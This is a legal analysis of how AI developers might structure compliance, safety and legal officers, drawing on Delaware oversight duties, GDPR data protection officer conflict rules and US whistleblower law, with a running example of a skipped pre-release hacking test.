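In *In re Caremark* (1996), Delaware's Court of Chancery held that directors must ensure the company has a system that gives them accurate information about whether it obeys the law. The same court extended a version of this duty to officers in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023).

Stockholders sued David Fairhurst, McDonald's former head of human resources, alleging that he ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment at the company. Fairhurst argued that only directors owed a duty of oversight. Vice Chancellor Travis Laster disagreed, holding that officers must make a good-faith effort to gather information about the areas they run and address serious warning signs or report them upward. For most officers, this duty covers their own department, but for a chief compliance officer it likely covers the whole company.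 An especially glaring warning sign might require an officer to report a problem even in another department.

To show a breach of this duty, stockholders have to show that the officer acted in bad faith, and carelessness isn't enough. Laster later dismissed the whole case before trial, including the claims against Fairhurst, because the stockholders hadn't shown that they could sue on the company's behalf without asking the board first.

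In the skipped-test example, an officer who learned that the test was missing and deliberately hid this from the board could be in breach, but an officer who relied on a wrong summary probably would not be. The on-call staff who let OpenAI's hacking test continue on 27 June would probably not be in breach either, since nothing suggests that they were corporate officers or acted in bad faith.

| Rule | Who has to deal with it | Position on joining the two posts | Force |
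|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer's integrity agreements | Pfizer, for the term of each agreement | Forbidden | A binding contract |
| The inspector general's guidance | Health care organisations | Advised against | Voluntary, as HHS OIG states |
| The Justice Department's Evaluation | Companies that federal prosecutors are investigating | Allowed, but prosecutors ask for reasons | Guides prosecutors and doesn't bind companies |
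| The Sentencing Guidelines | Companies convicted of federal crimes | Allowed; access to the board can preserve a discount | Judges must consider them but may depart from them |
| *In re McDonald's* | Officers of Delaware corporations | Allowed | A legal duty on officers, from a trial court's ruling |

Even in health care, a general counsel can usually run compliance without breaking the law. *Risk Managers Valued in Compliance Program Guidance from OIG* quotes an expert who says health care organisations often ask about this and who knows of no clear legal mandate against it. AI developers fall outside the inspector general's guidance, so they have to decide on the merits whether to combine the two roles.

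### One officer or two

If the researcher's report about the missing hacking test reaches a general counsel who also runs compliance, the arrangement could work very well on the first afternoon. The lawyer can order staff to preserve the test records, judge whether the company has broken California's SB 53, and call the chief executive, who is used to taking the lawyer's calls. No second department has to read the report, and legal and compliance can't each assume that the other is handling it.

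The two jobs can conflict when the company has to describe what happened. Its framework might require staff to test "material" changes to a model, which leaves room to argue that this release didn't need a new test. A lawyer defending the company should at least consider making that argument. A compliance officer who thinks the argument is bad should record a breach and tell the board. If one person has both jobs, that person settles the disagreement privately, and the directors may never learn that there was one. If two people have them, the board can hear both views.

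A good defence lawyer may advise a company to disclose misconduct early. Under current policy, the Justice Department declines to prosecute companies that disclose misconduct voluntarily, cooperate fully and fix the problem in time, if there are no aggravating circumstances, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Issues Corporate Enforcement Directive*. Prosecutors in its fraud division must also give great weight to concealment and threats to safety when they decide whether to bring charges. But the policy applies to crimes, and a skipped test may only be a breach of state law or a broken promise to the public. The lawyer then has less reason to recommend disclosure, so the compliance officer's separate judgment matters more.

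Attorney-client privilege can cover compliance investigations even when the two posts are separate, which weakens the case for combining them. In *In re Kellogg Brown & Root* (2014), a federal appeals court held that privilege could cover an investigation under a company's compliance programme if getting legal advice was one of its significant purposes. Staff who weren't lawyers had carried out interviews for the company's legal department. A separate compliance officer can therefore work under a lawyer's direction on the parts of an inquiry that need protection. Combining the posts may make privilege harder to claim, since a court would have to decide whether the officer was giving legal advice or doing ordinary compliance work.

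The better argument for combining the posts concerns authority. A general counsel probably attends the meetings where executives decide on releases, while a newly hired compliance chief may struggle to get invited. A company that separates the posts and gives compliance to someone junior could easily be worse off. The Pfizer agreement dealt with this by making the compliance officer a senior manager, and the inspector general suggests that the boards of large organisations have a say in the officer's appointment, performance review and pay. Without the board's involvement, a compliance officer who reports only to the chief executive is in much the same position as the lawyer if the chief executive pushed for the early release.

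The Tenet and Pfizer cases don't show which arrangement works better on average. Both became public because something had gone wrong, and companies where one person held both posts and quietly fixed problems would leave no such record. A fair test would compare similar companies with combined and separate posts, and would have to account for the likelihood that companies separate the posts after a scandal, as Tenet did.

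For the skipped test, two officers seem better than one if the developer can afford both. The compliance officer would determine whether the framework required the test and report the answer to the board, while the general counsel would advise on what the law required the developer to do next. They would also need a technical expert who had no part in the release.

The cost of a separate compliance officer is a problem for a start-up with a single lawyer. The inspector general advises small medical practices to name an existing employee as the "compliance contact", with quarterly reports to the owner or chief executive if there is no board. That person should have no responsibility for legal services but should stay out of billing only "whenever possible". An AI start-up that copied this literally could end up with a contact who also trains and releases models. In the case of the skipped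 test, that conflict would be worse than having a contact who also does legal work, and an office manager who can call the board chair directly might do better.

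## The European data protection officer and the test for conflicts of interest

American law mostly lets a company decide whether one officer can hold two jobs that may conflict. EU law is stricter about the data protection officer, who monitors how an organisation uses personal data. The officer may do other work, but the organisation must make sure that this work creates no conflict of interest. Regulators have fined companies for breaking this rule, and both they and the EU's highest court have had to decide what counts as a conflict.

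### What Articles 37 to 39 require

The European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) sets the rules for data protection officers. Under Article 37, public bodies must appoint an officer, except for courts doing judicial work. A company must appoint one if its core activities involve monitoring people regularly and systematically on a large scale, or handling large amounts of data about criminal convictions or sensitive matters such as health. EU countries can require officers in other organisations. A frontier developer with a popular chatbot would probably need one, though this depends on whether monitoring its users counts as a core activity.

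The officer can be an employee or an outside contractor, and a group of companies can share one. Under Article 39, the officer advises the organisation and its staff on privacy law, monitors whether they follow the law and the organisation's own policies, and deals with the regulator. On request, the officer also advises on impact assessments, which examine the risks of a planned use of data. None of these tasks involves deciding how the organisation uses the data.

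Article 38 protects the officer's independence. The organisation must involve the officer in every data protection issue in good time and provide the resources the work needs. Nobody may tell the officer how to do the work, and the officer reports directly to the highest level of management. The organisation can't dismiss or penalise the officer for doing the job. In the earlier example, a compliance officer's bonus depends on the person under suspicion. If that officer had the same protection, the company couldn't lawfully cut the bonus because of an unwelcome finding, although its reason for the cut could be hard to prove.

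Article 38(6) of the GDPR allows the officer to have other duties, provided they don't result in a conflict of interest. The regulation doesn't define "conflict of interest".

### The X-FAB Dresden ruling

The leading case on the conflict-of-interest test concerns an employee of X-FAB Dresden, a German company. The employee, whom the court calls FC, chaired the works council, which represents staff in dealings with management. In June 2015, X-FAB, its parent company and the parent's other German subsidiaries each appointed him data protection officer. They removed him from that role in December 2017 at the request of Thuringia's data protection commissioner, and did so again as a precaution in May 2018, once the GDPR applied.

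FC sued to keep the post, and X-FAB replied that nobody could properly do both jobs. For example, a works council may need staff records for its work, and its chair would then help decide how to use those records, while the data protection officer has to monitor that use. FC won in two courts. X-FAB appealed to Germany's Federal Labour Court, which referred several questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

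One of the Federal Labour Court's questions concerned a German law that allowed a company to dismiss its data protection officer only for "just cause", even if the reason had nothing to do with the officer's work. The GDPR protects officers only from dismissal for performing their tasks. The court also asked whether chairing the works council created a conflict of interest.

The CJEU's *X-FAB Dresden GmbH & Co. KG v FC* (2023) allows countries to give officers this stronger protection, as long as national law doesn't stop a company from removing an officer who is no longer independent because of a conflict of interest. Keeping such an officer in place would undermine the independence that the protection is meant to secure.

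On the second question, the CJEU held that a second post is not a conflict in itself, because Article 38(6) expressly permits a data protection officer (DPO) to have other duties. But the company can't give the officer duties that "could impair the execution of the functions performed by the DPO". One of those functions is to check independently why and how the company uses personal data, so the officer can't take on a job that involves "determining the objectives and methods of processing personal data". National courts have to apply this test case by case, looking at the company's organisation and policies. The CJEU left the German court to decide whether FC had a conflict of interest.

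Lawyers usually call this the "purposes and means" test. The phrase comes from earlier guidance by the EU's privacy regulators, which Matheson's *Two Hats, Many Clashes* quotes. The purpose is why an organisation uses the data, and the means are how. If a developer trains a model on its users' conversations, the purpose might be to make the model more helpful. The means would include which conversations it uses, whether it removes names first, and how long it keeps them. Someone who made those choices would have an obvious reason to find them lawful.

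However, the test seems to be only part of the rule. The judges introduced it with "in particular", as a consequence of the officer's duty to monitor compliance. The broader rule covers anything that could impair the officer's work, so a second job might create a conflict even if it involves no decisions about personal data, which matters most for lawyers.

### How regulators have applied the rule

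The best-known penalty, against the large Belgian telecoms company Proximus, came almost three years before the ruling. Proximus had sent some customers' invitations to switch to electronic invoices, and later some of the invoices, to the wrong email addresses. While looking into the leak, the regulator found that the company's data protection officer also headed compliance, risk management and internal audit.

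Proximus argued that all three departments only gave advice, so the officer decided nothing about how the company used data. Belgium's privacy regulator, the Autorité de protection des données, disagreed in *Décision quant au fond 18/2020 du 28 avril 2020* (2020), holding that whoever runs a department decides why and how it uses personal data. Because the officer also ran the three departments, nobody independent was left to check their use of data. The regulator also worried about confidentiality, because internal audit findings can get an employee dismissed and staff may not confide in a data protection officer who also runs the audits.

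The regulator dropped its other allegations, including one that Proximus had kept the officer out of decisions about data leaks. It found that Proximus was wrong to claim that the law only required it to inform the officer. In practice, however, the officer analysed the risks and gave advice before the business made the final decision. The regulator approved of this division of work and said the officer should advise on the decision without sharing responsibility for it.

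The fine was €50,000, according to AKD's *The Belgian Data Protection Authority fines Proximus for DPO's conflicting functions* (2020). Proximus had sales of about €3.9 billion in 2019, so the fine equalled roughly seven minutes of revenue. The order to end the conflict probably mattered more. A company spokesman told Computable, a technology magazine, that Proximus still believed its arrangement was lawful but would change the officer's position.

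The same regulator fined a bank €75,000 in December 2021, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The bank's data protection officer also led two risk departments and its special investigation unit. The bank argued that these were second-line departments, which supervise the business without running it. The regulator replied that the departments couldn't supervise without using personal data, and that the bank's own records listed many kinds of data they used. Being in the second line under the three lines model is therefore a weak defence against a finding of conflict, at least in Belgium.

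The Belgian reasoning goes rather far, because almost every manager decides something about personal data, if only how to store the team's holiday requests. Even a data protection officer with no other job must decide how to file the complaints people send in. The approach in *X-FAB Dresden* seems better because it requires considering all the circumstances, which should allow a court to separate trivial decisions from those that most need checking. Proximus and the bank might still have lost under this approach, since audits and investigations can do employees serious harm.

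Berlin's data protection commissioner had a much clearer case in 2022. *Interessenkonflikt des betrieblichen Datenschutzbeauftragten* (BlnBDI, 2022) describes an online retail company whose data protection officer was also managing director of two service companies in the same group. Those companies used the retailer's customer data to handle its orders and customer service, so the officer had to check whether two companies under their own management obeyed privacy law.

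The commissioner warned the retailer in 2021, found the same officer in place in 2022, and imposed a fine of €525,000. In setting the amount, the commissioner considered the group's annual revenue, in the hundreds of millions of euros, and the retailer's deliberate decision to keep the officer for almost a year after the warning. The retailer got some credit for cooperating and for ending the conflict before the proceedings finished. It could still challenge the fine when the commissioner announced it. Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR penalties, still listed the fine at the full amount in August 2026.

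| Case | The data protection officer's other job | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Proximus, Belgium, 2020 | Head of compliance, risk management and internal audit | €50,000 |
| A bank in Belgium, 2021 | Head of two risk departments and the special investigation unit | €75,000 |
| An online retailer in Berlin, 2022 | Managing director of two companies that used the retailer's customer data | €525,000 |
| A diagnostic laboratory in Austria | Managing director of the laboratory | €5,000 |

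Mondaq's *Austrian company fined for appointing MD as DPO* describes the Austrian laboratory, which had about 200 employees and ran Covid tests. Its case is the simplest of the four, since a managing director can hardly avoid deciding how the company uses data.

### Four common combinations

The Proximus decision makes it risky for one person to be both data protection officer and compliance officer. The American inspector general's advice treats the combination as a matter of workload and leaves out the compliance department's own use of data. If a compliance officer investigating a leak decides to search employees' messages, the data protection officer should ask whether the search is necessary and how many people it affects. When one person holds both posts, nobody independent asks those questions. A compliance officer who only writes policies and trains staff would have a better case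 for holding both posts under *X-FAB Dresden*.

An in-house lawyer can be a natural choice for data protection officer, because the job includes advising on privacy law. A conflict arises when the company has to defend itself. EU guidance quoted by the Autorité de protection des données gives the example of an outside data protection officer whom a company asks to represent it in court on data protection matters. That lawyer may decide nothing about how the company uses data, and could pass a narrow test of whether the officer determines the purposes and means of processing. But the officer must also cooperate with the regulator, while the company's lawyer may want to tell the regulator as little as the law allows. A general counsel would be in much the same position.

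A security chief and a data protection officer both protect personal data, but good security also involves collecting data about people, such as who opened a file, when they logged in, and what they copied. A frontier developer worried about theft of its models might record almost everything its researchers do on their computers. The security chief would decide how much to record and how long to keep it, and would therefore be deciding the means of processing personal data. The EU guidance lists the head of IT among the posts likely to create a conflict, and A&L Goodbody's *Belgian DPA issues €50,000 fine for DPO's conflicting company roles* cites a Bavarian decision about an IT manager that supported the Belgian approach.

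A data protection officer already has a duty of confidentiality and a direct line to top management, and the EU's whistleblowing directive mentions privacy officers as possible recipients of reports. Receiving a whistleblower's report and passing it on would probably create little conflict of interest. Investigating the report is harder to justify, because the investigator decides whose records to collect and what to keep about the accused. The Belgian bank's special investigation unit did work of this kind.

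The GDPR also may not protect a data protection officer who handles safety reports. Article 38 forbids dismissing the officer for performing their tasks, but the tasks listed in Article 39 concern data protection. If the researcher in the skipped-test example reported the missing hacking test to the officer, and the company then sacked the officer for pursuing it, the GDPR might not protect the officer. A rule like Germany's would offer more protection, because it requires just cause for any dismissal. A developer that wants its data protection officer to receive safety reports should put equivalent protection in the officer's contract.

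### A similar test for safety officers

No law applies the purposes and means test to AI safety, but a developer could adopt a similar one. The safety officer, here the person who checks whether the company follows its safety framework, could hold any other post that doesn't involve deciding whether to train or release a model, or which safeguards are sufficient. Those decisions are the nearest equivalent to deciding why and how a company uses personal data.

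The officer who approved the release in the skipped-test example would fail the conflict-of-interest test. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer would also fail it if they judged a report about a deployment they had approved. A safety lead who recommended the hacking test but had no vote on the release would pass. Under Proximus' procedure for data leaks, the data protection officer similarly gave advice beforehand and the business made the final decision.

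Designing the tests is a harder case. If a developer copied the Belgian reasoning, the head of the team that writes the hacking tests could not be the safety officer, because choosing the tests means choosing the team's methods. The company might then struggle to find anyone who understood the tests well enough to check them. If it followed *X-FAB Dresden* instead, it would ask whether designing the tests impairs the officer's judgment about a particular kind of report. The designer has no obvious reason to excuse a failure to run a test, but should not judge a complaint that the test was too easy.

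The analogy is weakest on the power to stop a release. A data protection officer can advise against a use of data but has no veto under the GDPR, which makes it easier to stay independent. AI safety may need someone who can act faster. When OpenAI's on-call staff let the hacking test continue on 27 June, advice to a committee would have been of limited use unless someone could also halt the test. But a safety officer with a veto also decides which releases go ahead, and may later have to defend those decisions.

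A reasonable compromise would be to let the officer halt a test or release for a few days, while executives still decide whether to approve it. The board or internal audit could review cases in which the officer had good reason to step in and didn't. The officer would still have some responsibility for the outcome, but much less than if they had signed the approval.

Developers can also have a deputy or an outside expert handle reports about any release the safety officer approved. This was less practical for the Berlin retailer, because its service companies used customer data every day and the officer's conflict never went away. A model release, by contrast, happens on a particular date and has a named approver. Stepping aside works if the officer approves releases only occasionally. An officer who approves every major release would have to step aside from most of the serious reports, and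 the company might as well give the job of judging them to someone else.

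## American whistleblower rules for compliance officers, auditors and lawyers

Unlike data protection officers in Europe, American compliance officers have no general legal protection against dismissal for doing their job, so one who loses a job over an unwelcome finding usually has to rely on whistleblower law. Congress wrote the main federal statutes after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s and the financial crisis of 2008, with fraud against investors in mind. They work best for employees who discover wrongdoing by chance and are more complicated for people whose job is to receive reports, investigate them or give legal advice about them.

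### Awards for people who handle reports

Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates securities markets, can pay a whistleblower 10% to 30% of what the government collects if a tip leads to penalties of more than $1 million. A compliance officer who reads every hotline report might earn more by forwarding the best ones to the SEC than by getting the company to fix the problems. When the SEC proposed its rules, it received more than 240 individual comment letters, many about the programme's effect on internal compliance.

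The SEC responded with Rule 21F-4(b)(4), which generally denies awards for information that people obtained through such jobs. According to the eCFR's *§ 240.21F-4 Other definitions*, the government's online text of the regulation, the exclusion covers employees whose principal duties are compliance or internal audit, as well as outside firms that do compliance work or investigate possible violations. Directors and officers are ineligible if someone else told them about the misconduct, or if they learned of it through the company's system for finding violations. An executive who personally saw a colleague falsify a result could still seek an award. A compliance officer generally can't get round the rule by passing the information to a friend, because the exclusion would apply to the friend too.

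The rule has three exceptions for these groups. A compliance officer can qualify if they have a reasonable basis to believe that telling the SEC is necessary to prevent conduct likely to cause substantial financial injury to the company or its investors. The second exception applies if the company is obstructing an investigation. The third applies once 120 days have passed since the officer gave the information to the audit committee, the chief legal officer, the chief compliance officer or a supervisor. If one of them evidently knew already, the 120 days run from when the officer received the information.

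These rules only govern eligibility for awards. A compliance officer may report a securities violation to the SEC immediately, and doesn't have to qualify for an award to be protected from retaliation under Dodd-Frank.

Suppose the developer in the skipped-test example has told investors that it tests every model's hacking ability before release. Skipping the test could make that statement misleading, and therefore a securities violation. The researcher reports the skipped test to a compliance manager on 1 March. The manager tells the general counsel on 8 March, and the company does nothing.

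| Date | Event | Effect on an award |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The researcher reports to the compliance manager | She has 120 days to take the same information to the SEC |
| 8 March | The manager tells the general counsel | The manager's 120-day wait begins |
| 29 June | The researcher's 120 days end | If she has gone to the SEC by now, it treats her information as if it had arrived on 1 March |
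| 6 July | The manager's wait ends | The manager can now qualify under the 120-day exception |

The researcher can therefore report internally first without losing her priority with the SEC. She can also get credit for what the company's own investigation finds, if the company passes its results to the SEC. The manager is in a weaker position. By 6 July the SEC may already have the researcher's account, and the manager would then have to add something material to it. If SEC investigators question the manager before that date, the manager's information no longer counts as voluntary and the manager probably loses the chance of an award.

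The SEC has paid awards under these exceptions. In August 2014 it announced an award of more than $300,000 to an employee with audit and compliance duties, its first to someone in such a job. The employee had reported wrongdoing internally, including to a supervisor, and went to the SEC after the company took no action within 120 days. In April 2015 a compliance officer received between $1.4 million and $1.6 million under the exception for preventing financial injury, after managers learned of impending harm to investors and failed to stop it. The SEC named neither the recipients nor the companies, so the announcements don't show how the companies treated them.

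Four months is a long time to wait when a dangerous model is already in use. If the wait had started on 27 June, when OpenAI's on-call staff let the hacking test continue, it would have ended on 25 October, about three months after the Hugging Face attack became public. The exception for preventing injury has no waiting period, but it covers only financial harm to the company or its investors, so a compliance officer who feared that a model would help someone attack a hospital would have to argue that the attack would also cause such harm.

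### Employees who report only inside the company

Paul Somers, a vice president at Digital Realty Trust, alleged that the company fired him soon after he reported suspected securities violations to senior managers. He hadn't reported them to the SEC. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held unanimously that he couldn't sue under Dodd-Frank, because the statute defines a whistleblower as someone who provides information to the SEC.

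The federal government had argued that this reading would leave auditors and lawyers exposed, since they often have to report internally first. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg replied in the Court's opinion that Dodd-Frank protects them as soon as they also tell the SEC. That is correct, but it doesn't help someone whose employer retaliates before they tell the SEC. In the example, the company could fire the compliance manager on 9 March without liability under Dodd-Frank. Telling the SEC at once is safest for the manager, but doing so before the 120 days are up may cost the manager an award.

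The ruling also gives other employees a reason to avoid internal reporting channels. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports staff at AI companies, warns them about this and cites research finding that internal whistleblowers account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. That figure does not by itself show that internal reporting is riskier, because if most employees report internally first, they would make up most of the cases even if doing so carried no extra risk. AIWI's advice to see an independent lawyer before making a serious report is sensible whether or not internal reporting is riskier.

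The older Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the collapse of Enron, does protect internal reports. Section 806 forbids public companies and their contractors from retaliating against employees who report misconduct to a supervisor, to someone in the company with authority to investigate, to a federal agency or to Congress. The report must concern mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, a breach of an SEC rule, or a breach of a federal law against defrauding shareholders. The employee needs only a reasonable belief that the violation occurred.

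Section 806 is less generous than Dodd-Frank in other ways. An employee has 180 days to complain to the Labor Department, a deadline that Somers missed, whereas a Dodd-Frank plaintiff can go straight to court and generally has six years. Only Dodd-Frank doubles lost pay.

*Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024) made section 806 easier to use. Trevor Murray wrote research for UBS customers about commercial mortgage-backed securities, and SEC rules required him to certify that his reports reflected his own views. He told his supervisor that leaders of the bank's trading desk were pressing him to skew the research in their favour. UBS fired him, citing cost cuts. A jury found for Murray, but an appeals court threw out the verdict because he hadn't proved that UBS intended to retaliate.

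The Supreme Court disagreed, again unanimously. An employee has to show that the report contributed to the dismissal, but doesn't have to show that the employer was hostile about it. The employer then loses unless it proves, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee without the report. In February 2025 the appeals court set aside Murray's verdict a second time, finding that the trial judge had defined "contributing" too loosely, and ordered a new trial.

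The burden of proof matters a great deal when an employer's motive is disputed. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI says her objections had nothing to do with the dismissal and accuses her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch argue that almost nobody can prove retaliation in such a case. Under the *Murray* standard, an employee in her position wouldn't need evidence that anyone wanted to punish her, but she would still have to show that a whistleblower statute covered her concerns.

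### When reporting is part of the job

Employers can also object that compliance staff who report a problem were only doing their jobs. In *McKenzie v. Renberg's* (1996), a personnel director told her employer that it might be underpaying staff for overtime, and the company fired her. A federal appeals court held that she had no retaliation claim under the overtime law, because monitoring pay was her job and she hadn't stepped outside that role to oppose the company. Lawyers call this the "manager rule".

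The argument for the rule is that a compliance officer may flag a dozen possible violations in a month, and if each one counted as whistleblowing, the company could hardly discipline the officer for anything without facing a lawsuit. But the rule takes protection away from the people most likely to find a violation and best able to judge it. At an AI developer, it could also exclude safety researchers, whose work consists largely of reporting what is wrong with a model. The researcher in the example is in a slightly better position because she came across the missing test while doing something else.

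Courts apply the manager rule under some statutes but not others. For section 806, the Labor Department's review board rejected it in *Robinson v. Morgan Stanley* (2010), a case brought by an internal auditor. The board found nothing in the statute that requires a report to fall outside the employee's duties. Federal judges don't have to follow the board, and in 2024 the Supreme Court told them to interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to agencies. The board's reading seems right on the text, but a compliance officer can't be certain every court will agree.

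Bullock and Arnold (2025) explain in *Whistleblower Protections Comments* that California Labor Code section 1102.5 protects employees who report violations of any federal, state or local law, whether to the government or within the company. Since 2014 the section has applied "regardless of whether disclosing the information is part of the employee's job duties". If the skipped test broke the developer's published framework, it may have violated SB 53. Section 1102.5 would protect a compliance officer in California who reported this to the board, even though the report did not mention investors.

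California also uses a burden of proof much like the one in *Murray*. However, Section 1102.5 doesn't stop an employer from acting against someone whose outside disclosures violate the confidentiality of trade secrets or of communications with lawyers, and much of the evidence about a frontier developer's model could qualify as a trade secret.

| Law | Who has to receive the report | What it has to concern | Employers covered |
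|---|---|---|---|
| Dodd-Frank | The SEC | Securities violations | Public and private |
| Sarbanes-Oxley section 806 | A supervisor, a company investigator, a federal agency or Congress | Listed frauds and breaches of SEC rules | Public companies and their contractors |
| California Labor Code section 1102.5 | A supervisor, someone in the company who can investigate, or a government body | A violation of any law or regulation | Employers in California |

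### Lawyers and the duty to report up the ladder

The SEC treats lawyers separately because a lawyer who learns of misconduct has a duty to the client as well as a possible interest in an award. According to the eCFR, the exceptions for compliance staff, including the 120-day wait, don't apply to information from privileged communications or from representing a client. A lawyer can use such information to seek an award only where the SEC's rules for lawyers, state ethics rules or some other authority would permit the disclosure.

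Those SEC rules are known as Part 205. Section 307 of Sarbanes-Oxley required the SEC to write them, after Congress asked why Enron's lawyers hadn't stopped the fraud. They apply to lawyers who practise before the SEC on a company's behalf, which includes advising on documents the company files with the SEC. They probably wouldn't cover an in-house lawyer who works only on employment disputes.

A lawyer who finds evidence of a material violation of securities law, a material breach of fiduciary duty or a similar violation must report it to the company's chief legal officer, or to that officer and the chief executive. The chief legal officer must then inquire into the report and, unless the inquiry gives good reason to think there was no violation, take reasonable steps to get the company to respond appropriately. If the lawyer doesn't get an appropriate response within a reasonable time,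 the lawyer must report the evidence to the audit committee, another committee of independent directors, or the full board. A lawyer who reasonably believes that telling the chief legal officer and chief executive would be futile can report directly to the directors.

This last provision matters when one person is both general counsel and compliance officer. Suppose that person had approved the statement to investors about testing, and a junior lawyer then discovered the missing test. Without the provision, the junior lawyer would have to report it first to the person least likely to welcome the report. Part 205 also allows a company to set up a special committee, with at least one audit committee member and two other independent directors, to receive lawyers' reports. A lawyer who reports to that committee has done everything the rule requires.

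Part 205 allows, but does not require, a lawyer to reveal confidential information to the SEC without the company's consent. The lawyer must reasonably believe that doing so is necessary to prevent a material violation likely to cause substantial financial injury to the company or investors, to repair such an injury if the company used the lawyer's services to cause it, or to prevent perjury or fraud in an SEC proceeding. The SEC considered requiring lawyers to resign and notify it of their resignation if the board failed to act, but never adopted the requirement.

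None of these purposes covers danger to the public, so a lawyer worried about that must rely on state ethics rules. The American Bar Association's model rule allows a lawyer to reveal confidences to prevent reasonably certain death or serious injury. California, where several frontier developers have their headquarters, allows it only to prevent a crime likely to cause death or serious injury. A California lawyer who learned that a client was about to release a model that was lethal but legal to release could argue with the executives, appeal to the board and resign, but probably couldn't warn anyone outside the company.

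### Wadler v. Bio-Rad

Sanford Wadler had been general counsel of Bio-Rad Laboratories, a California maker of medical and research equipment, for more than 20 years when he began to suspect that its staff were paying bribes in China. In February 2013 he gave the board's audit committee a memo about his suspicions. An outside law firm investigated and found no evidence of bribery in China, and Bio-Rad fired him that June.

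At trial the company blamed Wadler's performance and behaviour for his dismissal. Jurors saw a critical review dated April 2013, but data from the computer file indicated that someone had created it in July, after the dismissal. The judge also allowed Wadler to use privileged communications to prove his claims. Without them, a general counsel could hardly show what he had reported or how the executives reacted.

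In February 2017 the jury awarded Wadler $2.96 million in lost pay and $5 million in punitive damages. Dodd-Frank doubled the lost pay, which brought the total to about $10.9 million. Bio-Rad appealed, and the Supreme Court decided *Digital Realty* while the appeal was pending. Since Wadler hadn't gone to the SEC before Bio-Rad fired him, he lost the Dodd-Frank claim and the extra $2.96 million.

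In 2019, the appeals court also threw out the section 806 verdict. The trial judge had told jurors that the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the federal law against bribing foreign officials, counted as a "rule or regulation" of the SEC. The court held that it didn't, because it is a statute passed by Congress. The court sent that claim back for the trial judge to consider a new trial.

The roughly $8 million award that survived rested on California's common-law rule against firing someone for reasons that violate public policy. Wadler had followed the reporting steps that Part 205 sets out for lawyers, up to the audit committee, but the appeals court set aside both of his federal verdicts. A general counsel who did the same in a state with weaker employment law might have recovered far less.

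### When a developer lists its shares

Securities fraud law already applies to a private developer when it sells shares to investors, so its staff can report fraud to the SEC. The Sarbanes-Oxley rules take effect in stages as the company goes public. Part 205 begins to cover its lawyers when it files to register shares. Anthropic reached this point with its public filing on 26 October 2026 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Section 806 covers the company's employees once the registration takes effect and the company has to file regular reports.

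Section 301 applies once the shares start trading on an exchange. The audit committee, made up of independent directors, must have procedures for receiving, keeping and handling complaints about accounting, internal accounting controls and auditing. Employees must be able to submit concerns about questionable accounting or auditing confidentially and anonymously. The committee can hire its own lawyers and advisers, and the company must pay for them. A newly listed company has up to a year to make every member of the committee independent, so this reporting channel may be weakest just after the listing.

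Complaints to the audit committee would give staff a route that doesn't depend on the general counsel or the chief executive, a considerable improvement at a company where those two control the hotline. But a complaint that nobody ran the hacking test isn't an accounting complaint. The law allows a board to send the committee safety reports too, but the directors would then need someone to explain the tests to them, because exchanges require financial knowledge on an audit committee but not knowledge of machine learning.

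A company that lists its shares also makes more statements to investors, and some of them will be about safety. An employee who reports that one of these statements is false is reporting possible securities fraud, even if her main concern is the model. This is probably the best argument for bringing AI safety within the existing rules, but it depends on what the company told investors. A developer that said its models might be dangerous and its testing incomplete would be much harder to accuse of fraud than one that boasted about its safeguards.

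### Dangers that break no securities law

Suppose the developer runs every test, describes the results accurately and releases a model that the researcher believes could help someone make a biological weapon. She has a serious safety concern but no obvious securities violation to report. The SEC's award programme, Dodd-Frank and section 806 would probably not help her. Neither would California's section 1102.5, unless some other law forbade the release.

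Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter in June 2024 asking for a right to warn the public. Sayidali and colleagues explain that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help them because the risks they feared weren't yet illegal. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing the New York Times, reports that OpenAI employees had complained of weak oversight of model testing. Executives reportedly dismissed their warnings to keep releases on schedule. Whistleblower laws might not help these employees either, because weak oversight can be dangerous without being unlawful.

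Bullock and Arnold point out that one possible remedy, protecting reports that a company broke its own safety policy, would reward companies for weak policies, since a developer that promised nothing would have nothing for its staff to report. They prefer the approach of the law for federal employees, which protects anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure shows a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Railway workers have similar protection when they report hazardous conditions in good faith. California's SB 53 takes a version of this approach, but only for covered employees, meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

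### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

A federal bill would extend protection for such reports nationwide. Senator Chuck Grassley, who had pursued Tenet Healthcare for having one person serve as both general counsel and compliance chief, introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) explains that the bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors of AI companies who report violations of federal law in the development or use of AI, security weaknesses that might let outsiders steal the technology, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger to public safety. The bill offers no financial awards to whistleblowers.

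The provision on dangers would cover the biological weapon example if the researcher reasonably believed that the company wasn't responding properly. Protection for reporting the skipped test is less certain. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) warn in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the bill could leave out employees who report violations of state AI laws, such as SB 53. The researcher would have to describe the missing test as a danger, not just a breach of the framework. They also think that evaluators contracted to test frontier models could lack protection, which would be strange, since developers rely on them to find the dangers.

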